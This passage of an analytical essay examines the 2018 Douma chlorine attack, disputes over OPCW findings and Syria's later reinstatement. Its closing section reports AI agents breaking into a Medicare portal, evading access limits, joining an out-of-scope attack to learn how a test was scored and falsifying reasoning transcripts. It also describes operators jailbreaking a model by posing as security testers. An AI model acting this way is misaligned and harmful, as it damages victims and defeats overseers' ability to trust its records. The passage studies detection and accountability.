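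Journalists brought the story to a wider public, and some were careless. According to Bellingcat, Fisk published the doctor's explanation without finding or visiting the building where most of the victims died. The *Daily Mail* and Fox News also covered the leaks of late 2019. Shulgin then cited that coverage to Security Council members as a reason to doubt the OPCW, and the Courage Foundation mentioned it in a letter to the UN Secretary-General. This repetition could make one set of leaked papers look like several independent sources.

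The notes, headlines and signatures show how the story reached the public, but not how many people saw it or whether it changed what they believed. Zanders gave an experienced observer's opinion about diplomats, not a measurement.

### Dissent, error and disinformation

The evidence of knowledge and intent differs a great deal between the people involved.

Henderson's conduct looks like sincere dissent. He conceded to his managers that he might be wrong. In his UN statement he called his results "technically indisputable", which was overconfident, but he also proposed that he and the FFM's three experts defend their work in front of each other, and that a panel acceptable to both sides judge any remaining disagreement. Somebody trying to deceive would have little reason to propose that.

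Some official claims were simple misreadings of the FFM's long technical report, and there is no sign that they were deliberate. Syria asked how a cylinder with a fuse and explosives could have hit a roof without exploding, but the FFM had never written that the cylinder had a fuse or explosives. Russia thought that a report of 70 to 500 casualties conflicted with 43 deaths. The OPCW uses "casualties" to mean people who survived.

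Repeating a claim after it has been corrected is harder to excuse. In May 2019 the OPCW told Russia in writing that the FFM's report nowhere said an aircraft had dropped the cylinders, and that the FFM had taken witnesses' public statements into account. Eight months later, Shulgin told Council members that the report did describe cylinders dropped from the air and that the FFM had ignored the witnesses in The Hague. He knew the OPCW's answers, since he complained about them in the same speech. He had a point about the cylinders, because the FFM's finding does imply that they fell, but much less of one about the witnesses.

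The claim about Britain is more serious. Lavrov and Konashenkov both said that Russia had irrefutable evidence for it, but neither produced any. An official can be honestly mistaken about what happened in Douma, but he knows whether he has such evidence. With an accusation this serious, their failure to produce it is good reason to suspect a lie. It does not prove one, because governments do withhold intelligence to protect their sources, as the Pentagon did when it cited "various intel" for the airstrikes.

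There is no comparable evidence that the Working Group disbelieved what it published. Its members overstated Henderson's findings and accused officials of complicity in murder on very little evidence, but they are as likely to have believed these claims as to have been lying.

The strongest evidence of intent concerns the Syrian security services. If the three medics are telling the truth, officials threatened witnesses, told them what had happened, recorded their confidential interviews with inspectors and misled them about the purpose of a film that was later televised. Some of these officials may have believed there had been no attack. Even so, pointing a gun at a doctor and cutting his answers for broadcast suggest an effort to control his account rather than to find out what he saw.

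### Why doubt found an audience

Many people who doubted the official Western account had never heard of the Working Group. On 13 April 2018, before any missile had been fired or any inspector had reached Douma, Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of Britain's Labour Party, left open the possibility that Assad's government was not responsible. AOL's *Britain was behind Syrian 'chemical attack', Russia claims* (2018) reports that he accused the British government of "waiting for instructions" from President Trump. Nobody outside a few governments had seen much evidence then, so it was reasonable to wait for some.

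Much of this caution came from the memory of Iraq, which the United States and Britain invaded in 2003 on the basis of intelligence about chemical and other weapons that turned out not to exist. At the January 2020 meeting Syria's ambassador, Bashar Jaafari, said that governments were trying to repeat in Syria what had happened in Iraq. Several signatories of the Courage Foundation's letter had personal reasons to make the same comparison. Scott Ritter had inspected Iraqi weapons sites for the UN, Hans von Sponeck had run its humanitarian programme there, and Katharine Gun had leaked a secret document to try to stop the war. Bustani had lost his post at the OPCW in 2002, in a vote that the United States had pressed for while he was trying to bring Iraq into the Convention. These experiences gave them good grounds to distrust a Western government's claims about chemical weapons, but were not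 evidence of what had made a hole in a roof in Douma.

The airstrikes gave Russia its most effective argument. Shulgin could ask why anyone should criticise him for presenting witnesses early when three governments had launched more than a hundred missiles on the day the inspectors arrived. This was a fair question, though it did not make his witnesses more reliable, and none of the three governments was there to answer it.

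On 9 April Nebenzia mocked the government's opponents for speaking sometimes of chlorine, sometimes of sarin and sometimes of a mixture. In July the OPCW reported that its laboratories had found no nerve agent, so the sceptics had been right about sarin. People easily confuse chemicals on a night of bombing, and the error had no bearing on whether there was chlorine at Location 2. But anyone who mainly remembered the word "sarin" from the first reports could now cite the OPCW as proof that those reports had been false.

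## The attribution to the Syrian air force and what governments did with it

On 27 January 2023 the IIT reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Mi-8/17 helicopter of the Syrian air force had dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40 on 7 April 2018. It found that the helicopter had flown from Dumayr airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit. The IIT could conclude from the dents and holes only that a helicopter had dropped the cylinders from low altitude. To establish whose helicopter it was, the team used flight observations, satellite images, witnesses and a comparison with earlier attacks.

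### From a helicopter to an air force

The firmest step in the attribution is the inference that if a helicopter dropped the cylinders, it was Syrian or Russian. The armed groups in Douma had no aircraft. According to the OPCW's 2023 report, the Syrian and Russian air forces had sole control of the airspace over the city that evening, and no aircraft of the international coalition was there. Syria and Russia deny that anything fell from the air, but neither has suggested that another country's aircraft was over Douma.

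Fourteen witnesses placed the attack between 19:10 and 19:38, shortly after sunset. Flight observers had logged no helicopters over Douma since 17:40. The observers began seeing helicopters again at 19:04, and by 19:59 they had counted at least 11 circling over the city.

The IIT considered seven airbases within range of Douma. Observers recorded activity at only two of them that day. At Sin, 82 kilometres from Douma, they saw a take-off at 15:35, far too early for the attack. Dumayr, 32 kilometres east of Douma, was the only one of the seven active between 19:00 and 20:00. Five helicopters left Dumayr heading south-west during the relevant period, and observers saw five over Douma.

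| Take-offs from Dumayr | Mi-8/17s seen over Douma |
|---|---|
| 19:00 (two) | 19:10 |
| 19:09 | 19:22 |
| 19:16 | 19:26 |
| 19:23 | 19:38 (two) |

At its top speed of 250 kilometres an hour, a Mi-8/17 covers 32 kilometres in just under eight minutes, and witnesses put the flight at eight to 15 minutes. Four of the take-offs fit a sighting 10 to 15 minutes later. On this matching, the remaining helicopter, one of the 19:00 pair, does not appear until 19:38. The gap is not a contradiction, because the observers were noting aircraft as they circled, not when they arrived. The times fit the group as a whole but do not identify a particular aircraft. The IIT could not tell whether one helicopter dropped both cylinders or two dropped one each.

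The IIT wrote that observers recorded no helicopter activity at Dumayr between 17:40 and 19:04, but six paragraphs later it wrote that two helicopters took off there at 19:00. Although the four-minute discrepancy does not affect the conclusion, outsiders cannot check which time is right because the logs are unpublished.

The IIT also did not explain how closely anyone was watching the other airbases, or why its list omits Mezzeh, a military airport on the edge of Damascus. These omissions hardly affect the identification of the state responsible, because a helicopter from any of these bases would still have been Syrian or Russian. They matter more for the claim that the helicopter belonged to the squadron at Dumayr.

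### Why the Syrian air force and not the Russian

The helicopter's operator was harder to establish because both air forces flew Mi-8/17s in Syria at the time. The IIT wrote that it had received no "conclusive information" that anyone but the Syrian air force was operating the ones over Douma. This reverses the burden of proof, because investigators who name a state need evidence against that state, not just a lack of conclusive evidence against another.

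The IIT had evidence against Syria, most of it indirect. Sources it considered credible said the Syrian air force had assigned the Tiger Forces seven Mi-8/17 helicopters from a brigade normally based at Hama. Satellite images show two Mi-8/17s newly parked at Dumayr on 18 February, the day the assault on eastern Ghouta began, and eight on 25 March. By 11 April, three days after Jaysh al-Islam negotiated its surrender, none were in the same parking areas. Observers logged about 90 take-offs from the base on 7 April, more than on any other day in the period.

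The IIT also had credible information about a workshop at Dumayr for making or loading barrel bombs. Satellite images showed buildings suitable for storing such equipment but did not confirm that there were chemical weapons at the base.

The best evidence for the attribution is the pattern of earlier attacks. The IIT had already found that Syrian Mi-8/17 helicopters dropped similar chlorine cylinders on Ltamenah on 25 March 2017 and on Saraqib on 4 February 2018, two months before Douma. In both cases it had information that the Tiger Forces had asked for the chlorine. But the same team reached all three findings by the same methods, so a systematic error would affect them all.

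The IIT also later calculated a much lower flight height for Douma than it had discussed for Ltamenah, where it suggested that a helicopter could reduce the risk from ground fire by flying at about 4,000 metres. The Ltamenah attack took place in daylight, but the IIT pointed out that the Douma flight took place after sunset and in a sky crowded with aircraft. It had also heard that Jaysh al-Islam once captured a surface-to-air missile system, but understood that the system was no longer in use by April 2018.

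None of the UN or OPCW investigations in Syria has attributed a chlorine attack to Russian aircraft. The squadron, the base and the two earlier attacks gave the IIT good grounds for naming the Syrian air force, though this attribution is less certain than the finding that the cylinders fell.

### The general and the order

The Tiger Forces had a leading role in the assault on eastern Ghouta. Their commander, Brigadier-General Souheil al-Hassan, set up his operations at Dumayr, and the IIT found reasonable grounds to believe that the seven helicopters were under his direct command.

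At least two sources described the order to the IIT. They said that in the early evening of 7 April, Syrian officers at Dumayr discussed using chlorine munitions that night. By their account, al-Hassan had asked for the munitions, and Major-General Jamil Hassan, the head of Air Force Intelligence, passed the request to an officer who arranged their delivery and loading.

The IIT could not corroborate this account and did not rely on it. It also did not rely on a radio call sign, "Dika 427", which several sources linked to the helicopter that carried out the attack. The IIT had what was said to be a transcript of a radio exchange with Dumayr, but the time of the exchange did not match that of the attack, and the IIT could not connect it to a particular flight.

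The IIT's decision to leave the most dramatic evidence it had out of its findings is a sign of care. Publishing that evidence was more questionable, because an official document now names two generals in connection with an order that the IIT considered unproven.

The team found no sign that a rogue unit had acted alone. It had information from an earlier investigation that the army's General Command had, by this stage of the war, left the use of chlorine to commanders in the field, but it added that responsibility still rests with the higher authority. The team could not identify the target. Some witnesses suggested the nearby hospital, but nobody could reliably aim such a cylinder at a particular building.

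### Russian forces at Dumayr

Several of the IIT's sources said that Russian forces shared the base with the Tiger Forces. The two had worked closely since early in Russia's intervention. A video from 17 February 2018 shows al-Hassan addressing his troops with Russian bodyguards around him. Two months earlier, President Vladimir Putin had congratulated him in person on an offensive against the Islamic State.

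The IIT obtained no information indicating that any state other than Syria took part in the attack. It also wrote that it could not reach definitive conclusions about the chain of command, "including in relation to the involvement" of other states. It therefore neither accused Russia nor cleared it. The Russians at Dumayr shared the base with the Syrian squadron and may well have known what its crews were loading, but the IIT presented no evidence that they did.

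### What outsiders can check

The IIT worked on Douma for two years. It assessed 66 witness statements, 27 from people it had approached itself and 39 from the FFM and other bodies. It considered more than 19,000 files and data on 70 samples, and consulted ten outside experts. Only five of the 66 witnesses were women, although women and girls made up well over half of the dead.

The team could not compel anyone to give evidence, and Syria kept it away from the two buildings. The Syrian government did not answer a December 2021 note inviting it to submit information, suggest lines of inquiry or meet the team at a place of its choosing. Neither Syria nor Russia supplied any official flight records.

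In *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*, a speech he gave as head of the IIT, Oñate (2023) said that the team had drawn no inference from Syria's refusal to cooperate. That was proper for an investigator. The flight logs for one evening could have helped Syria's case more than years of diplomatic notes, but an air force at war has other reasons to keep its logs secret, so their absence is only weak evidence of guilt.

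The flight observations are the hardest part of the attribution to verify. The IIT refers to "spotters" but does not name the people who kept the logs or explain how they recognised the type of helicopter after dark. These people would have been in danger while Assad was in power, but his fall has removed part of that danger, so the OPCW could now consider publishing more.

It also blacked out many names, but inconsistently. In one paragraph the Russian chief of staff praises a redacted brigadier-general, and two sentences later Putin congratulates "Al-Hassan". Every OPCW member, including Syria and Russia, can request the classified annex that contains the redacted passages, but independent researchers could not read it.

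### Whether the OPCW may name a culprit

Russia objects to the legal basis of the IIT. In January 2022 the OPCW asked Russia for anything that might help identify the perpetrators. The Russian mission offered no evidence about Douma. It replied that the decision of 27 June 2018 was *ultra vires* (beyond the members' powers), and that Russia therefore had no duty to cooperate.

Under the Convention, the OPCW verifies that states respect the ban, which includes investigating whether chemical weapons have been used. No article requires it to set up a team to identify the culprit. Russian diplomats have argued that this task belongs to the UN Security Council, and that members who wanted to give it to the OPCW should have amended the treaty. Russia could have blocked either route, because it has a veto in the Council and a single opposing vote defeats an amendment.

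The members based their decision on Article VIII, paragraph 20. The Conference of the States Parties, the meeting of all the members, has the job under that paragraph of overseeing how the Convention is carried out, promoting its purpose and reviewing compliance. It is hard to review a state's compliance with a ban on using chemical weapons without asking who used them. An annex to the Convention supports this argument, because it already requires inspectors who investigate an alleged attack to report any information that might identify the weapons' origin. The June 2018 decision has similar wording and requires OPCW staff to report everything "potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. The IIT also leaves any ruling on a breach to the members.

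No court has ruled on the dispute, but the members' reading is the better one. The Convention expressly gives the Conference the tasks of reviewing compliance and penalising members, and it could not do either fairly in a case like this without finding out who was responsible. Russia is right that the Convention nowhere describes a standing team of this kind, but its objection concerns who may investigate and has no bearing on who dropped the cylinders.

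### Votes and penalties

Britain proposed the June 2018 decision at a special session of the Conference. Without a consensus, such decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and this one received 77 per cent.

| Date | Body | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2018 | Conference | Gives the OPCW the task of attribution in Syria | 82 to 24 |
| 9 July 2020 | Executive Council | Gives Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons | 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions |
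| 21 April 2021 | Conference | Suspends Syria's voting rights | 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions |
| 30 November 2023 | Conference | Recommends measures against transfers of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria | 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions |
| 9 July 2026 | Executive Council | Restores Syria's rights | Consensus |

In *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, Abdulghany, who heads the monitoring group Syrian Network for Human Rights, traces Syria's loss of its vote to three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017, not to Douma. The IIT's first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin in two of these attacks and chlorine in the third, which hit a hospital.

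The 41-member Executive Council responded in July 2020. It reasoned that if Syria had used these weapons, it could not have declared and destroyed all of them, as it had promised in 2013. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind the Ltamenah attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons and correct its original declaration, but Syria did none of this.

The Conference then used Article XII of the Convention, which allows it to restrict the rights of a member that fails to correct a breach. Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the Council or hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. It remained a member, with all its obligations, and could still attend meetings and submit documents. The IIT had published its report on Saraqib nine days before the vote, but did not publish its report on Douma until 21 months after it.

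Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) called the penalty "largely symbolic", but also saw it as a political signal. That seems right, since one vote among more than 190 was worth little and losing it did not make Assad's government cooperate.

When the IIT published its findings on Douma in January 2023, the foreign ministers of the United States, Britain, France and Germany condemned the Syrian government and told Russia to stop shielding it. Syria rejected the report. The members had already suspended some of Syria's rights, the main penalty available to them, so the Douma finding could add little. In November 2023 the Conference recommended that states block transfers of certain chemicals and dual-use equipment to Syria, but far fewer members voted for this than for the suspension, and more abstained.

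### Prosecutions

No court is known to have tried anyone for the attack of 7 April 2018. A separate French case concerns chemical attacks in August 2013, including one on Douma. In November 2023, French judges in that case issued arrest warrants for Assad, his brother Maher and two officers. France's highest court annulled Assad's warrant in July 2025 because he had been head of state when the judges issued it. The judges have since issued a new one.

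Jamil Hassan, the intelligence chief in the uncorroborated account of the order, has been convicted of other crimes. In May 2024 a Paris court sentenced him in his absence to life in prison over the disappearance and deaths of a French-Syrian father and son.

In May 2026 Hit 96.7, a radio station in the United Arab Emirates, reported on an investigation whose suspects include several former major generals under Assad. At least four were on European, British or American sanctions lists. The station gave no names because the investigation was ongoing, so it is impossible to tell whether any of them were involved in the Douma attack. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, has said that the country needs trials as well as the destruction of its weapons. "Accountability is a measure of nonrecurrence," he said in Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

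The IIT must share its evidence with a UN body in Geneva that prepares case files for national and international courts. A prosecutor would need more evidence than the IIT published, above all proof of who gave the order, which the IIT could not establish.

### Syria's return to the OPCW

Syria's treaty obligations continued after Assad's fall, because a treaty binds the state whoever governs it. When the OPCW's Director-General visited Damascus in February 2025, the new authorities told him that they accepted all of the organisation's mandates in Syria, which Abdulghany notes include the IIT's. Syria had dropped its objection to the team that accused its air force, but its consent in 2025 does not settle whether the OPCW's members had the power to create the team in 2018.

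Under the 2021 decision, the suspension could be lifted only after the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every measure the Council had asked for in 2020. Syria had not met this condition by 29 June 2026, because OPCW staff still had 19 of 26 questions about its declaration open.

The members made an exception instead. On 28 November 2025 the Conference adopted OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Executive Council restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made" and stated that the decision set no precedent. The Council restored them on 9 July 2026 by adopting a proposal from Qatar. *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, counts 66 other states as co-sponsors. Newsday described the decision as a reward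 for Syria's "constructive engagement" and its willingness to destroy hidden stockpiles.

This exchange was sensible, because Syria's new leaders had opened sites and archives that Assad had kept closed, and it would have been odd to keep penalising them for his refusal. The drawback is that another government under suspension can now ask for similar treatment, whatever the members wrote about precedent.

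Syria remained bound by all its obligations. On the same day, the Council approved plans for verifying the destruction of munitions at al-Qutayfah, a town north-east of Damascus, and for monitoring storage sites there and in Homs. The OPCW estimated that its extra work in Syria would cost about €12.3 million in 2027.

#### The 42 bombs

OPCW inspectors and the Syrian authorities had found the munitions, dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, that May. Syria added to its declaration on 15 June. In August an OPCW team verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the head of the UN's disarmament office, told the Security Council about the destruction on 3 September. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that it was the first of its kind in Syria since 2014.

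The Indian news site ThePrint reported that Nakamitsu also listed another production facility, empty chemical munitions and a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents. The 42 bombs were in a treaty category for unfilled munitions, so the August operation destroyed empty casings, not stocks of chemical agent.

#### The meetings of November 2026

Survivors of chemical attacks attended the Executive Council's meetings in The Hague on 23 November 2026, the Syrian state news agency SANA reported (Ahmad, 2026, *Survivors of deposed regime's chemical attacks participate in OPCW meetings*). The next day the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, praised the Syrian government at the annual Conference and said that early that month a team had identified what it believed to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons. She had recently agreed with Syrian ministers in Damascus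 to speed up the work, according to Ibrahim (2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). She aims to make Syria an ordinary case within the OPCW.

Two days later, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile from Assad's programme under OPCW supervision, according to another SANA report, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

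Raed al-Saleh, the minister for emergencies and disasters, led the Syrian delegation and now speaks for Syria on chemical weapons. Before he joined the government, he headed the Syria Civil Defence, which was accused of faking the Douma attack.

### What the new access has produced on Douma

The OPCW has announced no new evidence about the Douma attack since Assad fell. Journalists obtained the most relevant new testimony, the retractions by the two doctors and the nurse.

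Inspectors have gathered a great deal of other material. Late in 2025 the Jordanian news site Ammon News listed seven deployments, inspections of 23 suspected sites, more than 6,000 documents, over 30 samples and interviews with at least nine witnesses. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* describes a further batch of papers. Most of this work concerns what Assad's government made and hid. The teams that investigate attacks still have their mandates, but since June 2025 they have worked within an Office of Special Missions that also handles the search for remaining weapons.

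The finds confirm that Assad's government gave the OPCW a false account of its chemical weapons for years, so its denials about particular attacks, including Douma, deserve less trust. But unfilled bombs and an ingredient of nerve agents cannot show who dropped the two cylinders of chlorine there.

If the flight records of the helicopter squadron at Dumayr survive in the old Syrian government's archives, they could confirm or contradict the anonymous observers' accounts. That government's own inquiry into the cylinders should also have left a file. Other records might explain why somebody moved the cylinders, or include the recordings of the medics' interviews. Nobody has said publicly that any of these records exist.

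Some evidence may already be gone, because Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites in Syria within days of Assad's fall. In an October 2025 decision, the OPCW Council (2025) said that "developments" since 8 December 2024 had disrupted the organisation's work there. Abdulghany worries that destroying old weapons could also harm criminal investigations. He wants inspectors to document each site and take samples under a proper chain of custody before the weapons are destroyed.

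Custody would matter for documents too, because the new government has as strong an interest in showing that the attack was real as the old one had in showing that it was staged. The leader of its delegation also has a personal interest. A flight log from Dumayr would be far more convincing if OPCW staff found it in place than if a ministry handed it over without a record of where it had been.

### What Russia says now

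On 15 July 2026, six days after the Council restored Syria's rights, the Russian mission to the OPCW welcomed what it called a political consensus within the organisation on closing the Syrian "chemical file", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Arabic (*روسيا ترحب بتوافق منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية بشأن إغلاق الملف الكيميائي السوري*, 2026).

The Russian wording goes further than the Council's decision. The Council restored Syria's rights while 19 questions about its declaration were still open, and it left the mandate to identify perpetrators in place. Dallafior's aim of treating Syria as an ordinary case is closer to the Russian wording, but she presented it as something still to be achieved.

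No Russian official is known to have withdrawn the claim that the attack was staged, but Russia can no longer cite the Syrian government's agreement. If the OPCW's members did close the file, the organisation would have less reason to ask what the Russian officers at Dumayr knew on the evening of 7 April.

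## What Douma implies for a visible breach of a ban on AI conduct

Anyone who wants to ban some kind of AI conduct, such as a weapon choosing its own human targets or a system breaking into computers, has to explain how a breach would come to light. A serious breach might be obvious, as the Douma attack was, since people filmed the dead the same night. But the OPCW still took almost five years to name the air force responsible, and Russia has not accepted the finding.

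"The breach was seen" combines four claims: harm occurred, the banned thing caused it, a particular party did it, and that party did it intentionally.

| Question | Douma | AI conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Did harm occur? | 43 people dead, on video but without autopsies | Sometimes visible, but it may be a copied file that nobody misses |
| Did the banned thing cause it? | Residues, dents and holes, with a full explanation only in 2023 | The damage can look the same whether a person or a system chose the target |
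| Who did it? | Flight observations and control of the airspace | Accounts, logs and network addresses, which the accused usually holds |
| Did they intend it? | Few innocent reasons to drop chlorine on a city, but no proof of who gave the order | The system's recorded reasoning and, separately, what its operators knew and wanted |

Chlorine counts as a weapon only if its holder has a forbidden purpose. Similarly, a program that probes a website for weaknesses may belong to a thief or to the site's own security staff. An AI system can also do something that neither its maker nor its user wanted, so a ban has to specify whose intent counts.

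The evidence of what caused the harm also differs. Chlorine left compounds in wood and paint that inspectors could collect two weeks later, but a choice of target made by software leaves no such residue at the scene.

### A drone in Libya

In 2020 forces of Libya's UN-recognised government used drones to attack retreating fighters of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote in its final report of March 2021 that the weapons included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that flies into its target and explodes. The panel said such weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Many news outlets took this to mean that a machine had hunted people on its own for the first time.

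But the panel had described how the weapons were programmed. It did not describe a particular strike or report that a drone acting alone had killed anyone. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

There was little dispute that drones had attacked Haftar's forces, or about which side had sent them. It was unclear whether a person or a machine had picked the target, which would determine whether the attack breached a ban on autonomous weapons. Wreckage can identify the model, but a Kargu-2 does the same damage either way. The operator's records might show how the target was picked, but the side that had used the drones held those records.

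The panel also did not need to settle it. Its job was to monitor sanctions, including an arms embargo, and delivering the drone to Libya breached the embargo however anyone used it. The FFM's mandate similarly did not include naming a culprit, so it did not name one. Many readers of both reports looked for an answer that the investigators had not been asked to give.

### A company accuses a state

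In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September, spent ten days mapping it and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had got the model to help by claiming to work for security firms testing defences.

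Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, citing a pace that reached several requests a second. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Because the model did most of the work but people made the main decisions, whether this would breach a ban on autonomous cyberattacks depends on the ban's wording. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute emphasised the human role in The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), saying that human orchestration "still anchors key elements".

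Anthropic named China "with high confidence" but, as The Star noted, did not disclose how it had identified the hackers or who the targets were. It also published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that other organisations can use to check their systems for the same attackers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts this with an advisory on Chinese state espionage from American and allied cyber agencies, which gave detailed indicators. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security expert Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint, and the researcher Daniel Card called the affair "a marketing stunt".

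China could reject the accusation without engaging with any evidence. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said he was not familiar with the specifics and dismissed "groundless accusations" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). The Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation", and Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that independent agencies had not yet confirmed it.

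Anthropic may well have been right. It could see the accounts and the requests, and admitting that spies had misused its product was embarrassing. It also had an interest in showing how powerful the product was, and it argued that the same abilities are crucial for defence. Outsiders could not weigh these motives against the evidence, and they had been in the same position before the airstrikes of April 2018.

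### A breach that only the accused had noticed

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. The agent had been researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the portal at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June.

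OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company wrote to the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It used an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. A victim can therefore be unaware of a harmful act by an AI system for months, which weakens the hope that a breach of a ban will be obvious.

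The harm was small. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor.

It was less clear whether the agent had hacked anything. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived copies of the portal's code sent visitors to an entry point that required no login, so the agent might simply have followed the site's directions. The files it wrote to the server might have been chart images, which the portal generated whenever someone requested a chart. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether this was a hack "in the normal sense of the term". Neither OpenAI nor the government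 had released the agent's activity logs.

OpenAI answered part of this in its email to the agency. According to Information Age, the company wrote that its model could get the server to run commands submitted through the portal's public side, without logging in, and had used this to read parts of internal program files and create a small test file. The agency's specialists confirmed a vulnerability on 15 September. The two accounts are compatible, because the agent could have entered as a guest and then made the server do things no guest should be able to do. But the description of what it did there still comes from OpenAI, and the logs would be better evidence than the email or old website code.

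Responsibility was easy to establish only because OpenAI accepted it. The company said that its models "took actions we did not intend". That is plausible, since the task was ordinary research, but a reckless company would also have reason to say it. Australia may avoid the problem of proving intent. An official review there recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, under which prosecutors would ask whether a company had taken reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm, and would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm.

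The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, concluded that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in timing and method. It also noted that developers can best see what their models do. This gives them much the same advantage over investigators that Syria had when it kept the cylinders and the flight records.

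### Traces on other people's websites

But companies do not hold all the evidence. In September 2026, four researchers announced in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that they had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a small German wiki run by volunteers. The agents described themselves as OpenAI's and were sharing answers to a web-research task. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, then had his own AI agent search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases in those posts. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that he and other volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

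*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents on the wiki were its own. The study, for the non-profit laboratory Transluce, used public records from a service that scans web addresses for threats. It found three attempts to hack providers of public data. The researchers linked the attempts on the Australian health institute and on Data USA, an American statistics site, to the wiki agents through shared targets, tactics and timing. They published their data and marked which evidence they were less sure of.

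They recorded the attempts on the health institute on 20 and 21 June, after the Medicare breach, so the records show similar conduct by related agents but not the breach itself. A follow-up by Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, also used a Portuguese web archive. It found two failed hacking attempts but no access to non-public information.

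These records, like the flight observers' logs from Douma, do not depend on the accused. They are better in one respect, because anyone can download the scan data, while the flight logs are still secret.

An agent's statement about what it is deserves much less trust. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) traced more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from a Chinese map service to agents on the cloud platform of the technology company Tencent. Some of the agents called themselves Claude, Anthropic's model, but the researchers thought they were probably mistaken. Someone trying to frame a rival could also tell a model to use the rival's name. The cloud platform is a better clue, but it points more directly to the owner of the computers than to the person using them. The researchers also had evidence consistent with the systems behind Tencent's own AI models.

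Sometimes even less is known. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* notes "Model and operator unknown" for a possible case from October 2026, in which agents seem to have searched old newspapers.

Outsiders found these agents because the agents had used public websites, often to get round limits on their internet access. A state running a similar system for espionage or sabotage would presumably take more care, so the recent successes are weak evidence of how often outsiders would catch such a system.

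### Reading intent from a log

An AI company can have a kind of evidence about intent that no investigator had at Douma. Many models write out their reasoning before acting, in text called a chain of thought, and the company can store it. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts with the chains of thought intact. It found that agents had joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and that the main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

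The IIT had nothing comparable, only uncorroborated accounts of a conversation among officers.

Still, a model's written reasoning is not always a faithful account of what drives its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts. These falsifications were all small in scale, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden ones. Transcripts also show the system's aims rather than the company's. The researchers had agreed with OpenAI not to examine how the behaviour arose in training or how well the safeguards worked, the two matters most relevant to whether the company had been negligent.

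OpenAI also chose the dates covered, supplied data on request instead of giving direct access, and could remove any non-public information from the text. The researchers spent six days at its offices. They praised its openness, and it gave them more data each time they pointed out a gap. They also stated at the start of the text that, except where they noted otherwise, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But their access depended on the company's goodwill. Syria also had a say in the terms of the FFM's work, and the FFM got much less help than the researchers did.

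### The liar's dividend

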